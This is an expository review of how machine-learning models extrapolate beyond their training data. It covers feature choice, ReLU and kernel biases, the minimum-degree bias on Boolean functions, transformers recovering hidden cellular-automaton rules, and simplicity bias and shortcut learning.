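TabPFN is a pre-trained network for tabular data that takes the training rows and the new row together as input and makes a prediction without changing its weights, so only the columns in the table differed between its two runs. The neural network had tanh units, which flatten out for large inputs, so its curve levelled off where a ReLU network's would have kept climbing or falling. Given raw x, both TabPFN and the neural network did worse outside the training range than a model that always predicted zero.

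Giving a linear model the features sin x and cos x nearly gives it the answer, since it then needs only the weights 1 and 0. The experiment therefore shows how much depends on the choice of features, and no model in the table learned from the data that the pattern repeats. If the true function is instead the degree-nine Taylor polynomial, the same sine-and-cosine models have an error of 99.8%. A sparse polynomial model fit to the Taylor polynomial's values continues it with no measurable error, but misses the sine by more than 9,999%.

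TimesFM, a pre-trained time-series forecaster, continued raw values of the sine with an error of 8.9%. When Aguilar and colleagues gave it values of the polynomial instead, it continued those as a sine too, with an error of 9.5% relative to the sine and 99.8% relative to the polynomial. Pre-training had evidently given it a strong bias toward repeating patterns.

### When the features are right and the model is wrong

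Even with the right features, a model can fail to extrapolate. The curves x² and 4^(x−1) nearly coincide between 1 and 2, but at x = 10 they equal 100 and 262,144. If the true function is x², taking logarithms of both input and output turns it into a straight line. Aguilar and colleagues found that a linear regression on the logarithms had an error of 3.2% between 2 and 10, while a neural network on the same logarithms had 83.3% and TabPFN 85.4%. Sine and cosine map the whole number line onto a circle that the training data already covered, but the logarithm only compresses it. On the log scale, the training inputs run from 0 to 0.69 and the test inputs go up to 2.30, so the model still has to extend a line beyond the training data. Linear regression does this by construction, whereas TabPFN kept its predictions within the range of outputs in its training rows.

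Kepler's third law gives a planet's orbital period from its distance to its star and the star's mass, and the relationship is linear when these quantities are expressed as logarithms. Trained on the log features of 1,881 real planets within half the Earth–Sun distance of their stars, linear regression and a neural network had almost the same error within that range, 4.2% and 4.4%. On 481 planets farther out, the error was 3.8% for linear regression and 60.9% for the neural network.

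Slightly wrong features can give lower error than the correct ones within the training range but much higher error outside it. On a synthetic periodic target, sine and cosine features with a frequency 10% too low gave an error of 0.004 within the range and 0.258 outside it, while features with the exact frequency gave 0.008 in both cases. On a target with four interacting inputs, supplying the correct features for only some of the inputs gave worse results than supplying none.

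Aguilar and colleagues' main test on image classification used Camelyon17, a collection of lymph-node tissue images from five hospitals that stain their samples differently. They trained a residual network on images from three hospitals to separate tumour from normal tissue and measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random tumour image above a random normal one. The AUC was 0.998 in distribution but averaged only 0.754 on a held-out hospital. Re-rendering every image in one standard stain, using a physical model of how dyes absorb light, raised the held-out AUC to 0.984 and cut its spread between random seeds about sixtyfold. A random colour transformation of the same mathematical form lowered it to 0.631, while standardising each image's colour channels, which requires no model of dyes, gave 0.987. These results are good evidence that removing each hospital's colour cast helps,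 but much weaker evidence that the physical model matters.

### What data from the training range can settle

Aguilar and colleagues' Proposition 1 limits what any procedure can learn from the training range alone. Suppose one of two known functions produced n observations, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and let ε be the root-mean-square gap between the functions over the training range. A test looks at the observations and names one of the functions. It has one probability of being right if the first function is true and another if the second is, and the lower of the two is at most

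Φ(√n · ε / 2σ)

where Φ(u) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below u. The reasoning is geometric. The n values that the first function predicts form a point in n-dimensional space, the second function's predictions form another, and the two points are about √n · ε apart. The best test names the function whose point lies closer to the data, and it errs when the noise carries the data more than halfway across.

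With 1,000 observations, a gap of 0.001 and noise of 0.1, √1000 × 0.001/0.1 = 0.316, half of that is 0.158, and Φ(0.158) = 0.563. So in the worse of the two cases, any test, including one based on training loss or cross-validation, can be right at most about 56% of the time. Reaching 95% would take about 108,000 observations. If the gap is exactly zero, as it is between the labels of "sin(x) is positive" and "x is positive", no number of observations would be enough.

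Proposition 1 has no implications for the sine experiment itself, as Aguilar and colleagues point out. With no noise, the formula allows a perfect test, and a careful enough analyst who knew the two candidates could have distinguished the sine from the polynomial within the range. The networks trained on raw x failed there because their bias favoured neither curve.

### A strip of data past the edge

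Observations just outside the range can be far more informative than extra ones inside it. At x = 4, less than one unit past π, the sine and the Taylor polynomial differ by 0.095. With noise of 0.1, a single measurement there identifies the right curve 68% of the time, which is better than the thousand measurements in the example above. At x = 5 the gap is 1.05, and a single measurement is right more than 99.9999% of the time. If the gap grows in proportion to distance from the edge, its root-mean-square size over a strip is proportional to the strip's width, so doubling the width helps as much as taking four times as many measurements.

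Aguilar and colleagues turned this into a way of choosing features. They validated each candidate on a segment just beyond its training data, rather than on random held-out examples. In 300 trials where the true function was a sine, this method picked the sine-and-cosine features every time. Cross-validation picked them 81.3% of the time, and in the other 56 trials it picked polynomials of degree seven or nine. Someone whose data all come from one range can still use the method by training on the interior of that range and validating on its edges.

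A strip of labelled examples beyond the training range can distinguish two classifiers only if it includes a point where their labels differ. The signs of the sine and the Taylor polynomial agree until about x = 5, so labelled examples between π and 4 would not distinguish them, although measured values there would. The strip also eliminates only the candidates that mislabel an example in it. One example at 3.2 with the label "negative" eliminates the rule "x is positive" but not "x lies between 0 and π", which gets x = 10 right by luck and x = 7 wrong.

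### Straight lines, and drift towards a constant

An image classifier has thousands of inputs, but along any fixed direction from the origin its output depends on only one variable, the distance. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, showed that ReLU networks trained by gradient descent quickly become linear along every such direction, and so fail to extrapolate most nonlinear functions. These networks can extrapolate linear functions if the training data are varied enough. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, caution that the theorem covers only ReLU. It also rests on the neural tangent kernel, an idealised description of how gradient descent trains very wide networks. When Rocha and colleagues measured a network built with GELU, a smooth unit common in newer networks, its output diverged on both sides, even though a single GELU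 flattens out on one side and is nearly linear on the other.

Far enough from the training data in any fixed direction, a ReLU network's score for each class is linear in distance. Unless two classes tie for the fastest-growing score, one class's lead grows without limit and its probability approaches 100%. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that this almost always happens. But pixel values are bounded, so an image can't be arbitrarily far from the training data, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that this rules out arbitrarily high confidence.

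In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) observed nearly the opposite for images and text. As inputs moved further from the training distribution, predictions drifted towards a constant, usually close to the best guess possible without seeing the input. For an ordinary classifier, that guess gives each label a probability equal to its frequency in the training data. They found this trend on eight datasets, in both convolutional networks and transformers, with shifts such as added noise and sketches in place of photographs. Exceptions included adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to cause errors.

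Their explanation is that a trained network's later layers respond mainly to patterns that training inputs produce. An unfamiliar image matches those patterns less well, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer until the output depends mostly on the network's bias terms, the constants that each layer adds regardless of input. Those constants produce roughly the best guess the network could make without seeing the input. In models that predict their own variance, the variance went up, which doesn't fit the simpler explanation that all outputs get smaller.

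The two results are compatible because they concern different changes to the input. Hein and colleagues move one input away from the training data without limit. Kang and colleagues rotate, blur or redraw images that stay within the normal pixel range, and the theoretical part of their paper restricts inputs to a ball of fixed size. A drift towards label frequencies also does not determine where the decision boundary lies. If 70% of the training e-mails are junk, a filter whose predictions reach those frequencies labels every unfamiliar message junk. If the classes are equally common, the label depends on the small amount of signal that remains.

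Kang and colleagues suggest choosing the training objective so that the constant output a model drifts towards on unfamiliar inputs is a safe one. Suppose a correct label scores 1, a wrong label scores −4 and abstaining scores 0. With ten equally common classes, always choosing the same label scores 0.1 − 3.6 = −3.5 on average. Abstaining is therefore the best constant output, and a model that drifts towards it will abstain more often on unfamiliar inputs without anyone having to detect them.

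### Agreement between models

Four of the learners in the opening example gave x = 10 the same wrong label, with no sign of uncertainty. Experiments on trained networks have found the same pattern. In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) trained more than 2,000 models to estimate properties of pictured objects, such as size and position. They withheld the upper end of each property's range from training, then tested the models on it. The models ranged from plain convolutional networks to large pre-trained ones, and nearly all gave values too close to the training average.

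On three of the four datasets, the models' predictions for the withheld values correlated with one another at 0.57 or more, and with the truth at −0.48 or less. As the true value rose, the models' predictions tended to fall together. On the fourth dataset, of generated faces, some models' predictions correlated positively with the truth. The failure was fairly limited to the property with the unfamiliar value, since a model shown an unusually large object could usually still predict its position.

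Newer architectures still have this problem. In 2026, Aguilar and colleagues tested a transformer and two more recent sequence models, Mamba and S4D, on a classification task in which the label depends only on position in a sequence and repeats with a fixed period. With standard position encodings, all three models made almost no errors within the training range but were wrong more than 96% of the time beyond it. With an encoding that contained the exact period, all three were almost perfect. An encoding with an adjustable frequency could have represented the right period, but training did not reliably find it.

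When networks share a bias, their agreement is not evidence of reliability, though practitioners often train several networks and treat it that way. Rocha and colleagues give an example with a wave pattern whose frequency changes with distance from the centre. Once an exact model had recovered the rule, it could be used to show that the training data determined the answer for 56.3% of the distant test inputs. Ensembles of deep networks gave wrong answers with high confidence on those inputs, and measures based on distance from the training data rated them the most uncertain of all.

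### How people continue a function

People also show inductive biases when they extrapolate. In *Superspace extrapolation reveals inductive biases in function learning*, Lucas, Sterling and Kemp (2012) showed participants two bars and asked them to set the length of a third. All 40 training examples lay along a single line in the space of possible bar lengths, so infinitely many functions fitted them, but the test covered the whole space. Most participants still gave answers closer to the true function than to any alternative considered, whether the true function was the average of the two bars, their product, their difference or the longer of the two.

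Other participants learned the same functions after a quarter turn of the input space. Rotation preserves distances, so a learner that relies on distance alone should have found both versions equally hard. On a scale where the longest bar is 1, people's mean error rose from 0.07 to 0.15 when the task was to average the bars, and from 0.05 to 0.13 when it was to match the longer bar. Error stayed about the same when the task was to copy one bar. This suggests that people try out familiar rules, although the rotated rules also required attention to the empty part of a bar, which may just be hard to see. The sample was small, with 32 people and as few as 11 for some functions.

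People seem better than ReLU networks at noticing when they are guessing. Yousefzadeh and Mollick (2021), in *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models*, cite experiments in which people were less confident when extrapolating than when interpolating, and their confidence was related to whether they were right.

### Two meanings of "extrapolation"

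So far, extrapolation has meant prediction on inputs outside the training support. Many papers instead define it as prediction outside the convex hull of the training examples, which is the smallest convex set that contains them all. Prediction inside the hull counts as interpolation. On a line the hull is an interval, and in a plane it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. On the number line, the two definitions gave nearly the same answer.

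Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that with more than 100 dimensions, a new example almost surely falls outside the convex hull of the training data, even if it comes from the same distribution.

Suppose each example has d independent features, all standard normal. A new example then lies about √d from the centre. It can be inside the convex hull of the training data only if at least one training example reaches at least as far in the same direction. Measured along that direction, the training examples' positions are also standard normal. With four features, the required distance is about 2, which roughly 2% of training examples reach. With 100 features, it is about 10, and the chance that a given training example reaches it is roughly one in 10²³.

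Pixels are far from independent, so measurements on real images are needed. In *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, Yousefzadeh (2021) examined MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and found that every test image lay outside the convex hull of the training images. For CIFAR-10, this remained true when he replaced the pixels with the 64 numbers that a trained residual network computes just before its output layer, even though 64 dimensions is below Balestriero and colleagues' threshold. The distances from the hull were moderate, at most about a quarter of its diameter.

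By this definition, even an ordinary in-distribution test is an extrapolation test. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that the definition is a doubtful indicator of how well a model will generalize. In an experiment that supports this conclusion, Yousefzadeh and Mollick moved each CIFAR-10 test image to the nearest point of the hull and classified the result with a trained network. The network's accuracy fell from above 90% to 33%. Moving the images from outside the hull to its surface had turned ordinary photographs into vague blends of several training images, of a kind the training distribution never produces.

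The definition can fail even in two dimensions. The features sin x and cos x place every number on a circle, and the hull of any finite set of points on a circle is a polygon. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) uses a similar picture to show that, in two dimensions, a new point can lie outside the hull with probability 1. In the sine and cosine features, the network with an error of 0.3% was extrapolating on practically every input, both between −π and π and between π and 3π, although a training point was always close by.

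The hull is still useful when there are few features. It can serve, for example, as the kind of "validity domain" that *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) describes, a region outside which engineers don't let an optimiser rely on a learned model. For classifiers of images or text, the training support is a more useful reference. It includes new photographs from the same source, even though they lie outside the hull. It excludes an equal blend of two training images, one of a cat and one of a truck, which the hull includes. Nobody can list everything a source of photographs might produce, so to be sure that an input lies outside the support, an experimenter needs to control the features of the data and deliberately leave out a value or combination.

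## A missing row of a truth table

Functions of yes-or-no inputs give an experimenter this kind of control. Fifteen such inputs have only 2¹⁵ = 32,768 combinations, so a program can list them all, remove a chosen set and train a network on the rest. The experimenter then knows which inputs lie outside the training support, and can write down the functions that fit the remaining inputs, as with the four spam rules.

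In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023) train a network in this setting until it makes practically no error on the seen inputs. They then measure its error on the unseen inputs, where its answers depend on its inductive bias.

### The lowest-degree fit

Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each take the value +1 or −1, and the target is their product x₁x₂, which is +1 when they agree and −1 when they differ. (This is XOR, apart from which label counts as positive.) If x₂ is +1 in every training example, x₁x₂ equals x₁ on all of them, so both functions fit the training data perfectly. On the unseen inputs x₂ is −1, so the target equals −x₁, and a network that has learned x₁ is wrong on all of them.

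Every function of ±1 inputs has exactly one expression as a weighted sum of products of distinct inputs. The majority vote of three inputs, for example, is (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2. Its degree is 3, the number of inputs in its longest product. Abbe and colleagues found that several kinds of network tend to return the "minimum-degree interpolator", which is the fitting function with the least weight on long products. Of two fitting functions, the one with the smaller sum of squared coefficients at the highest degree ranks first, and each lower degree matters only if all higher ones tie. The minimum-degree interpolator is unique, because the average of two different fitting functions with the same sums would also fit and would rank ahead of both. In the example, the minimum-degree interpolator is x₁.

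When one combination of two inputs is missing, this bias determines its predicted label. If the four combinations are the corners of a square and each label is plotted as a height, a function of degree 1 is a flat plane. Three corners determine that plane, so the prediction for the missing corner is the sum of its two neighbours minus the opposite corner. For the red square after partial exposure, with feps at +1 and daxes at −1, the prediction is 1 − 1 + 1 = +1, so the red square is classified as a fep, which matches the shape rule. For x₁x₂, when the combination with both inputs at −1 is missing, the same calculation gives −1 − 1 − 1 = −3, although the correct value is +1.

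A lemma in *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) shows that the minimum-degree interpolator ignores any input that never varied in training, so it cannot match a target that depends on that input.

### Why a network would have this bias

Abbe and colleagues prove the bias for three kinds of model, much simpler than the networks used in practice. One is the random features model, a network with a single hidden layer whose weights stay at their random starting values while training adjusts only the output weights. Suppose the target depends on a fixed number of the d inputs and the activation function is suitable. As the width of the hidden layer goes to infinity, gradient descent from zero output weights reaches the minimum-degree interpolator plus an error that vanishes as d grows.

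This happens because long products need large output weights. In a random hidden unit, any given product of k inputs has a squared coefficient of only about 1/dᵏ, so the squared output weights needed to build that product grow like dᵏ. Gradient descent from zero finds the fit with the smallest weights. In the example, every mixture (1 − α)x₁ + αx₁x₂ fits the training data. If the squared output weights sum to exactly d for x₁ and d² for x₁x₂, the mixture with the smallest weights has α = 1/(d + 1), or about 6% when d is 15.

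The other two proofs concern linear networks, which stack several layers but can compute only weighted sums of their inputs. Such a network can't represent x₁x₂, so the narrower question is whether it learns the effect of an input that is always +1 in training through that input's weights or through the constant term. When training starts from very small weights, the constant in the last layer learns fastest because its gradient isn't multiplied by those weights. It has already accounted for the effect by the time the other weights have grown. Abbe and colleagues prove this for "diagonal" networks, in which each input has its own chain of weights, and for fully connected networks with two layers under a condition on the starting weights. For deeper fully connected networks, it is a conjecture supported by experiments.

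They have no such theorem for transformers. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves a related result about sensitivity, the number of input bits that would each change the output if flipped alone. XOR has the highest possible sensitivity because flipping any bit changes its output. If the inputs are long enough, a randomly initialized transformer almost surely has some input for which no single flip changes the output. The proof covers only untrained networks and very long inputs, but the paper also reports that the bias toward low sensitivity persists after training.

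### Experiments with fifteen inputs

Abbe and colleagues trained a random features model and an encoder-only transformer, in which every position can attend to every other, on three tasks with 15 input variables. They repeated each experiment ten times. They identified the function each network had learned by calculating its coefficients from the network's outputs on both seen and unseen inputs.

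| Target | Missing from training | Minimum-degree fit | Its value on the missing inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | x₁ = x₂ = −1 | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | −3 instead of +1 |
| x₁x₂ − 1.25x₂x₃ + 1.5x₃x₁ | x₁x₂x₃ = −1 | x₃ − 1.25x₁ + 1.5x₂ | the target with its sign reversed |
| sum of the products of three neighbours, with the inputs in a circle | x₁ = x₂ = x₃ = −1 | the same sum, but with x₁x₂x₃ replaced by an expression of degree 2 | 8 too high |

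Both models came very close to the minimum-degree fit on all three tasks. In the second, half of all possible inputs are unseen, and the fit gets the sign wrong on every unseen input. The third tested whether symmetry would help. Its target stays the same when the inputs rotate around the circle, but the minimum-degree fit doesn't, and the networks learned the asymmetric function anyway. The transformer's mean squared error was 8.14, compared with 8 for an exact minimum-degree fit, which would be off by 8 on one eighth of all inputs.

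Abbe and colleagues reduced that error to 0.95 by adding a penalty for any change in the network's output when the inputs were shuffled. The penalty needs no labels, but it applies to random inputs that include the missing combination, and it adds information about the target that the training data don't contain. It also enforces more symmetry than the target has, since rotating the inputs leaves the target unchanged but shuffling them arbitrarily can change it.

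The same bias is one explanation for why networks struggle with inputs longer than those they trained on. For example, the product of all 15 inputs depends on whether the number of −1s is even or odd, and that number can serve as the length of the problem. If training includes only inputs with at most ten −1s, some function of degree 10 or less fits all of them. Abbe and colleagues prove that the minimum-degree fit then has a very large error over the full set of inputs. In their experiments, an ordinary multilayer network trained on shorter inputs put more weight on low-degree terms and less on the full product.

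### Where the bias weakens

Networks with four hidden layers, and very wide two-layer networks in the mean-field regime, learned a mixture of the minimum-degree fit and the target. Large learning rates could increase the target's share. The activation function also matters, because the random features model with ReLU units is not biased toward a product of three inputs over a product of four. When one of the four was always +1 in training, the model gave the two products equal coefficients, so their contributions cancel on the unseen inputs.

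The number of irrelevant inputs also mattered. When the target was a product of four inputs, one of them held at +1, the transformer almost recovered the true function if there were no other inputs. Adding a few irrelevant inputs brought back the minimum-degree bias. Abbe and colleagues regard such exceptions as boundary cases. Most practical problems do have many irrelevant inputs, but someone might test a transformer on a small truth table without any and draw the wrong conclusion.

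The most puzzling exception involves causal attention, in which each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Abbe and colleagues trained transformers of this kind on products of two inputs out of 16, with one of the two held at +1, and measured α, the target's share of the learned mixture. Some of the transformers had position embeddings, which are vectors that mark each input's place. Without these embeddings, α for the product of the first two inputs averaged 0.55 when the first was held fixed and −0.02 when the second was. Only one other placement of the eight had a large α, at 0.47. With position embeddings, the largest α was 0.17.

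These numbers look less impressive for a classifier. If the free input is x₁, the network's output on the unseen inputs is (1 − 2α)x₁ and the correct value is −x₁, so the sign is right only if α exceeds 0.5. The output is −0.10x₁ at α = 0.55, which is correct in sign, and 0.06x₁ at α = 0.47, which is not, though both are close to the decision boundary. A network can therefore lose most of its minimum-degree bias without coming to favour the true function.

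### Why similarity gives the wrong answer for XOR

The earlier example of strong evidence for a rule, a two-layer transformer that filled in a missing logical entry, comes from Gray's 2026 preprint *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*. Its main task is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each 0 or 1 and all update at once. A cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours, so an eight-row truth table describes the whole system. Under Rule 150, the new value is the XOR of these three values, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Gray withheld direct supervision for one of the eight rows, so the network never received a target for any cell whose three values matched that row.

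Flipping one bit always changes an XOR label. Of the seven remaining rows, the three that differ from the missing one in a single bit therefore have the opposite label, the three that differ in two bits have the same label, and the one that differs in all three has the opposite label. Let each row vote for its own label, with weight k₁, k₂ or k₃ according to its distance. The score for the correct answer is

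−3k₁ + 3k₂ − k₃

which is negative whenever closer rows have more weight. (If k₁ = k₂ and k₃ = 0, the vote is a tie.) With the RBF similarity used earlier, the weights are r, r² and r³ for some r between 0 and 1, and the score becomes (1 − r)³ − 1, which is negative for every such r.

Kernel regression and Gaussian processes do more than add up votes, but Gray proves that they too give the wrong answer with an RBF kernel. A counting argument shows that decision trees also fail. A leaf that leaves two of the bits free covers four rows, two with each label. If one of those is the missing row, the leaf has one training example with the correct label and two with the wrong one. The same imbalance arises in leaves of other sizes, and a forest of such trees makes the same error. Accordingly, nearest neighbours, kernel methods and forests all scored 0% on the missing row. The minimum-degree fit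 is also wrong here, giving the missing row −7 times its correct value.

### What the later time steps reveal

Gray's transformer did much better, given enough training. A run counted as a success if the network predicted at least 70% of the hidden cells correctly. After 50 passes through the training data, 8 of 80 runs had succeeded, all with one of two particular rows hidden. Gray then trained networks for 220 passes with one of the other six rows hidden, and 47 of 60 runs succeeded, some with perfect accuracy. All ten runs succeeded for four of these rows, but only three of ten and four of ten succeeded for the other two.

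The network could succeed because it had to predict several time steps in succession. Suppose the hidden row of the truth table is 111, and consider seven neighbouring cells:

0 0 1 1 1 0 0

After one step, the middle three cells are 0, ?, 0, where the question mark is the hidden output. After two steps, the middle cell is 1, and the network receives this value as a target. The visible rows of the truth table give 1 for 010 and 0 for 000, so the question mark must be 1. This deduction assumes that the same rule applies at every step, but it doesn't require a preference among rules.

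Gray used an exact equation solver to check how much the later time steps reveal. The solver could identify the hidden values in every sample from two time steps, but in none from one. The training method gave the network this information through "soft unrolling", which feeds the network's predicted probabilities for one step back in as the input to the next. A wrong prediction for a hidden cell then causes errors in visible cells at later steps, and gradient descent can trace those errors back to the hidden cell.

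In a related experiment, Gray hid eight of the 32 rows in the truth table of Rule D, which uses neighbourhoods of five cells. With soft unrolling, all ten runs succeeded, with an average accuracy of 96.7% on the hidden rows. When the network trained on single steps only, none of the ten runs succeeded, and the average was 63.1%. Rounding the intermediate predictions to 0 or 1 gave 65.5%. On another automaton, Rule 30, a few runs succeeded with rounding, even where a vote of the three nearest rows gives the wrong answer. Soft unrolling therefore makes recovery of the hidden rows much more reliable but isn't strictly necessary.

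The transformer and the similarity learners were therefore solving different problems. The proofs about voting and kernels concern a learner with seven labelled rows and no evidence about the eighth, whereas the transformer had indirect evidence that determined the answer. Gray concludes that transformers are not limited in principle to interpolating between similar examples, and the successful runs support this. They don't show how a transformer fills a gap that its training data leave open. Single-step training on Rule 150 would test that directly, and a transformer with the minimum-degree bias should predict the wrong label. The training curves hint at the same result, because accuracy on the hidden row stayed near 0%, well below chance, until the network had learned about 85% of the visible cells.

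Gray's second experiment used ordinary next-token training instead of unrolling. A transformer learned to identify pairs of operations, such as XOR followed by OR, from numbers they had produced. Gray withheld each of the 49 possible pairs in turn. Average accuracy on the withheld pair was 41.8%, against 4.3% for kernel regression. Here too, the training data contained enough information to identify the withheld pair. On the seven pairs for which Gray gives details, a search using operation tables estimated from the training examples was right at least 99% of the time. For one pair, the transformer's accuracy was 73.2% when it wrote out the intermediate values and 29.1% when it gave only the names of the operations. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) formally explains why such intermediate steps help with high-degree targets, under idealized assumptions about training.

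Gray's paper is a single-author preprint from a company, and no independent group appears to have repeated the hidden-row experiment. The closest separate work, *Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers*, trained transformers on sequences produced by many rules. The transformers generalized across rules and predicted the next state accurately, but their accuracy fell sharply when they had to predict several steps ahead without seeing the states in between. That work is relevant to whether transformers can learn automata, but it doesn't test whether they can recover a row they were never shown.

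## An easy and a hard feature that predict the label equally well

Most training data, such as photographs or sentences, don't form a truth table with a row to remove, so an experimenter can instead plant two features that each determine the label, train a network, and then break the link between one feature and the label at test time. If accuracy falls sharply, the network relied on that feature, and if accuracy doesn't change, the other feature was enough.

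One way to break the link is to reverse a feature, so that every test input has the wrong class's value. This produces a cue conflict like the red square's. The other way is to scramble the feature by giving each test input the value from another input picked at random. With two equally common classes, half of these values come from the right class by chance, so a network that uses only the scrambled feature scores 50%.

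### One cut or several

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, used scrambling to test whether networks use hard features at all when an easy one is present. They measured a feature's difficulty by the number of cuts needed to separate the classes. Their linear feature lay between 0.1 and 1 for positive examples and between −1 and −0.1 for negative ones, so one cut at zero separated them. A 5-slab feature divided the same range into five blocks with alternating labels and needed four cuts, and a 7-slab feature needed six. Each example had 50 features, which a random rotation then mixed together.

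In a version with images, Shah and colleagues joined a handwritten digit from MNIST to a photograph from CIFAR-10, one above the other. They always paired a zero with a car and a one with a truck.

The results below are AUCs, where 1 means perfect separation of the two classes and 0.5 is chance.

| Easy feature | Hard features | AUC, easy feature scrambled | AUC, hard features scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
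| linear | 49 5-slabs | 0.49–0.51 | 1.00 |
| one 5-slab | 49 7-slabs | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| digit | photograph | 0.50–0.53 | 1.00 |

The networks stayed accurate without the hard features (last column) but not without the easy one, which together show that they ignored the hard features. A network that used every feature could also stay accurate without the hard ones, but it would then stay accurate without the easy one too. Scrambling the hard features also left the distribution of the networks' scores essentially unchanged, so they were just as confident when 49 features contradicted the remaining one.

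The networks could learn the slabs. When Shah and colleagues removed the linear feature, the same networks reached 100% accuracy with the same amount of data. The two features were less evenly matched for the images, because one of the four networks, GoogLeNet, got only 95.4% right from the photographs alone. For that network, the digit was slightly more predictive as well as easier to learn.

In a further experiment, Shah and colleagues made the easy feature the worse predictor. They blurred the linear feature in 10% of examples, so that the best cut on it was right 95% of the time, and left 49 7-slab features that predicted the label perfectly. They tried 180 combinations of training settings for each of six networks. The best versions scored 94% to 95% on new data, so the bias lowered even in-distribution accuracy. When the linear feature was scrambled, they scored about 50%. Their accuracy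 on the training data was 98% or higher, so they had memorized most of the blurred examples without learning any of the slab features.

### What the networks gave up in margin

A classifier's margin is the distance from its boundary to the nearest example. A boundary that uses only the linear feature has a margin of 0.1. A positive and a negative example differ by at least 0.2 on each of the 50 features, so they are at least 0.2 × √50 = 1.41 apart, and a boundary that uses all the features can have a margin of 0.71. The networks learned the boundary that uses only the linear feature, though its margin is about a seventh as large.

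A classifier with a small margin can misclassify an input after only a small change to it. Shah and colleagues searched for a single small shift that would make a network misclassify most inputs. In the data with one linear feature, 99.6% of the shift they found was in that feature. Networks with different architectures had nearly the same weak point because they had learned nearly the same boundary.

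This is surprising because earlier work proved that gradient descent leads linear networks to the boundary with the largest margin. Shah and colleagues prove that ReLU networks with one hidden layer can behave differently. In their simplified data, the linear feature equals the label, +1 or −1. The slab feature is 0 for negative examples, and +1 or −1 with equal probability for positive ones.

The first steps of training suggest why the network relies on the linear feature instead of the slab. Early on, a weight moves roughly in proportion to the average of label times feature. That average is 1 for the linear feature and 0 for the slab, because the positive examples on the slab's two sides cancel out. By the time the network could use the slab, the linear feature has already removed nearly all the error. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the network still relied on the 5-slab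 rather than the 7-slab when the average was zero for both.

The initial weights also affect which features a network uses. When Shah and colleagues started training from a network that already relied on 7-slabs, it kept some of that reliance but also learned to use the linear feature.

### Predictivity and availability

A slab differs from a linear feature in the shape of its boundary. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) compared two features that each need only one cut, which they call the core feature and the shortcut, and varied how strongly each appeared in the input.

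A feature's predictivity, ρ, is the probability that its sign matches the label. In their data each feature follows a bell curve around +μ for one class and −μ for the other, with a standard deviation of 1, so a predictivity of 0.9 requires μ = 1.28. Availability covers everything that makes a model use a feature more than its predictivity would justify. Hermann and colleagues raised it mainly by amplification. Each input is a list of 100 numbers,

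x = α_s w_s z_s + α_c w_c z_c

where z_s and z_c are the values of the shortcut and the core feature, w_s and w_c are random directions of length 1, and α_s and α_c are the amplifications. Another way to change availability is to pass a feature through layers of a random network, which makes it harder to recover.

To measure reliance, they tested each trained model on a grid of 900 combinations of the two features. If A_s is the share of the grid on which the model's label matches the sign of the shortcut, and A_c the share on which it matches the core feature, their formula comes to

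reliance = 2(A_s − A_c)

as long as both shares are at least one half. It runs from −1 for a model that follows only the core feature to +1 for one that follows only the shortcut. Shortcut bias is the model's reliance minus that of the statistically optimal classifier.

The subtraction matters because some use of a shortcut can be correct. Suppose the shortcut is 85% predictive and the core feature 90%, and the two have a correlation of 0.6 within each class, as in these experiments. The optimal classifier then still uses the shortcut, but gives the core feature about 2.5 times as much weight.

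Linear models were nearly unbiased. A single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough to produce a bias, and adding layers increased it. When both features were equally predictive, the nonlinear networks favoured the amplified one, and with enough amplification they favoured it even when it was the worse predictor. Amplification multiplies a feature by a constant, like coding a link as 2 instead of 1 in the spam example. It adds no information, because dividing by the same constant undoes it.

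Hermann and colleagues also derive the effect from the neural tangent kernel, which idealizes very wide networks. A linear network is equally sensitive to both features at any amplification. With an approximate ReLU kernel, the feature with the larger product αμ has more influence, where α is the feature's amplification and μ increases with how well it predicts the label. Since μ is 1.04 for an 85% shortcut and 1.28 for a 90% core feature, the shortcut overtakes the core feature once its amplification is 1.28/1.04 ≈ 1.24 times as large. The derivation assumes very little spread within each class, and the difference between the two features appears only in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure, so it predicts the direction of the bias better than its size.

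In images, a feature can be amplified by making it larger. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features, and a residual network relied more on the larger object even when it was less predictive. In the Waterbirds photographs, where the background is the shortcut, they found that enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or removing the background's colour each raised accuracy on birds shown against a background that didn't match their class.

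Outside such experiments, researchers have to estimate availability because they don't set it themselves, and their estimate may also reflect predictivity. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that its measure of a shortcut's availability rose as the shortcut became more correlated with the true label. The measure can also fail to detect a shortcut that the network learns after another one.

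### When many cues tie

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) test which of several cues a network relies on. In training, every cue points to the same label. In a test image, the cues can point to different labels. For example, the size of a small blue triangle might point to one label, its shape to another and its colour to a third.

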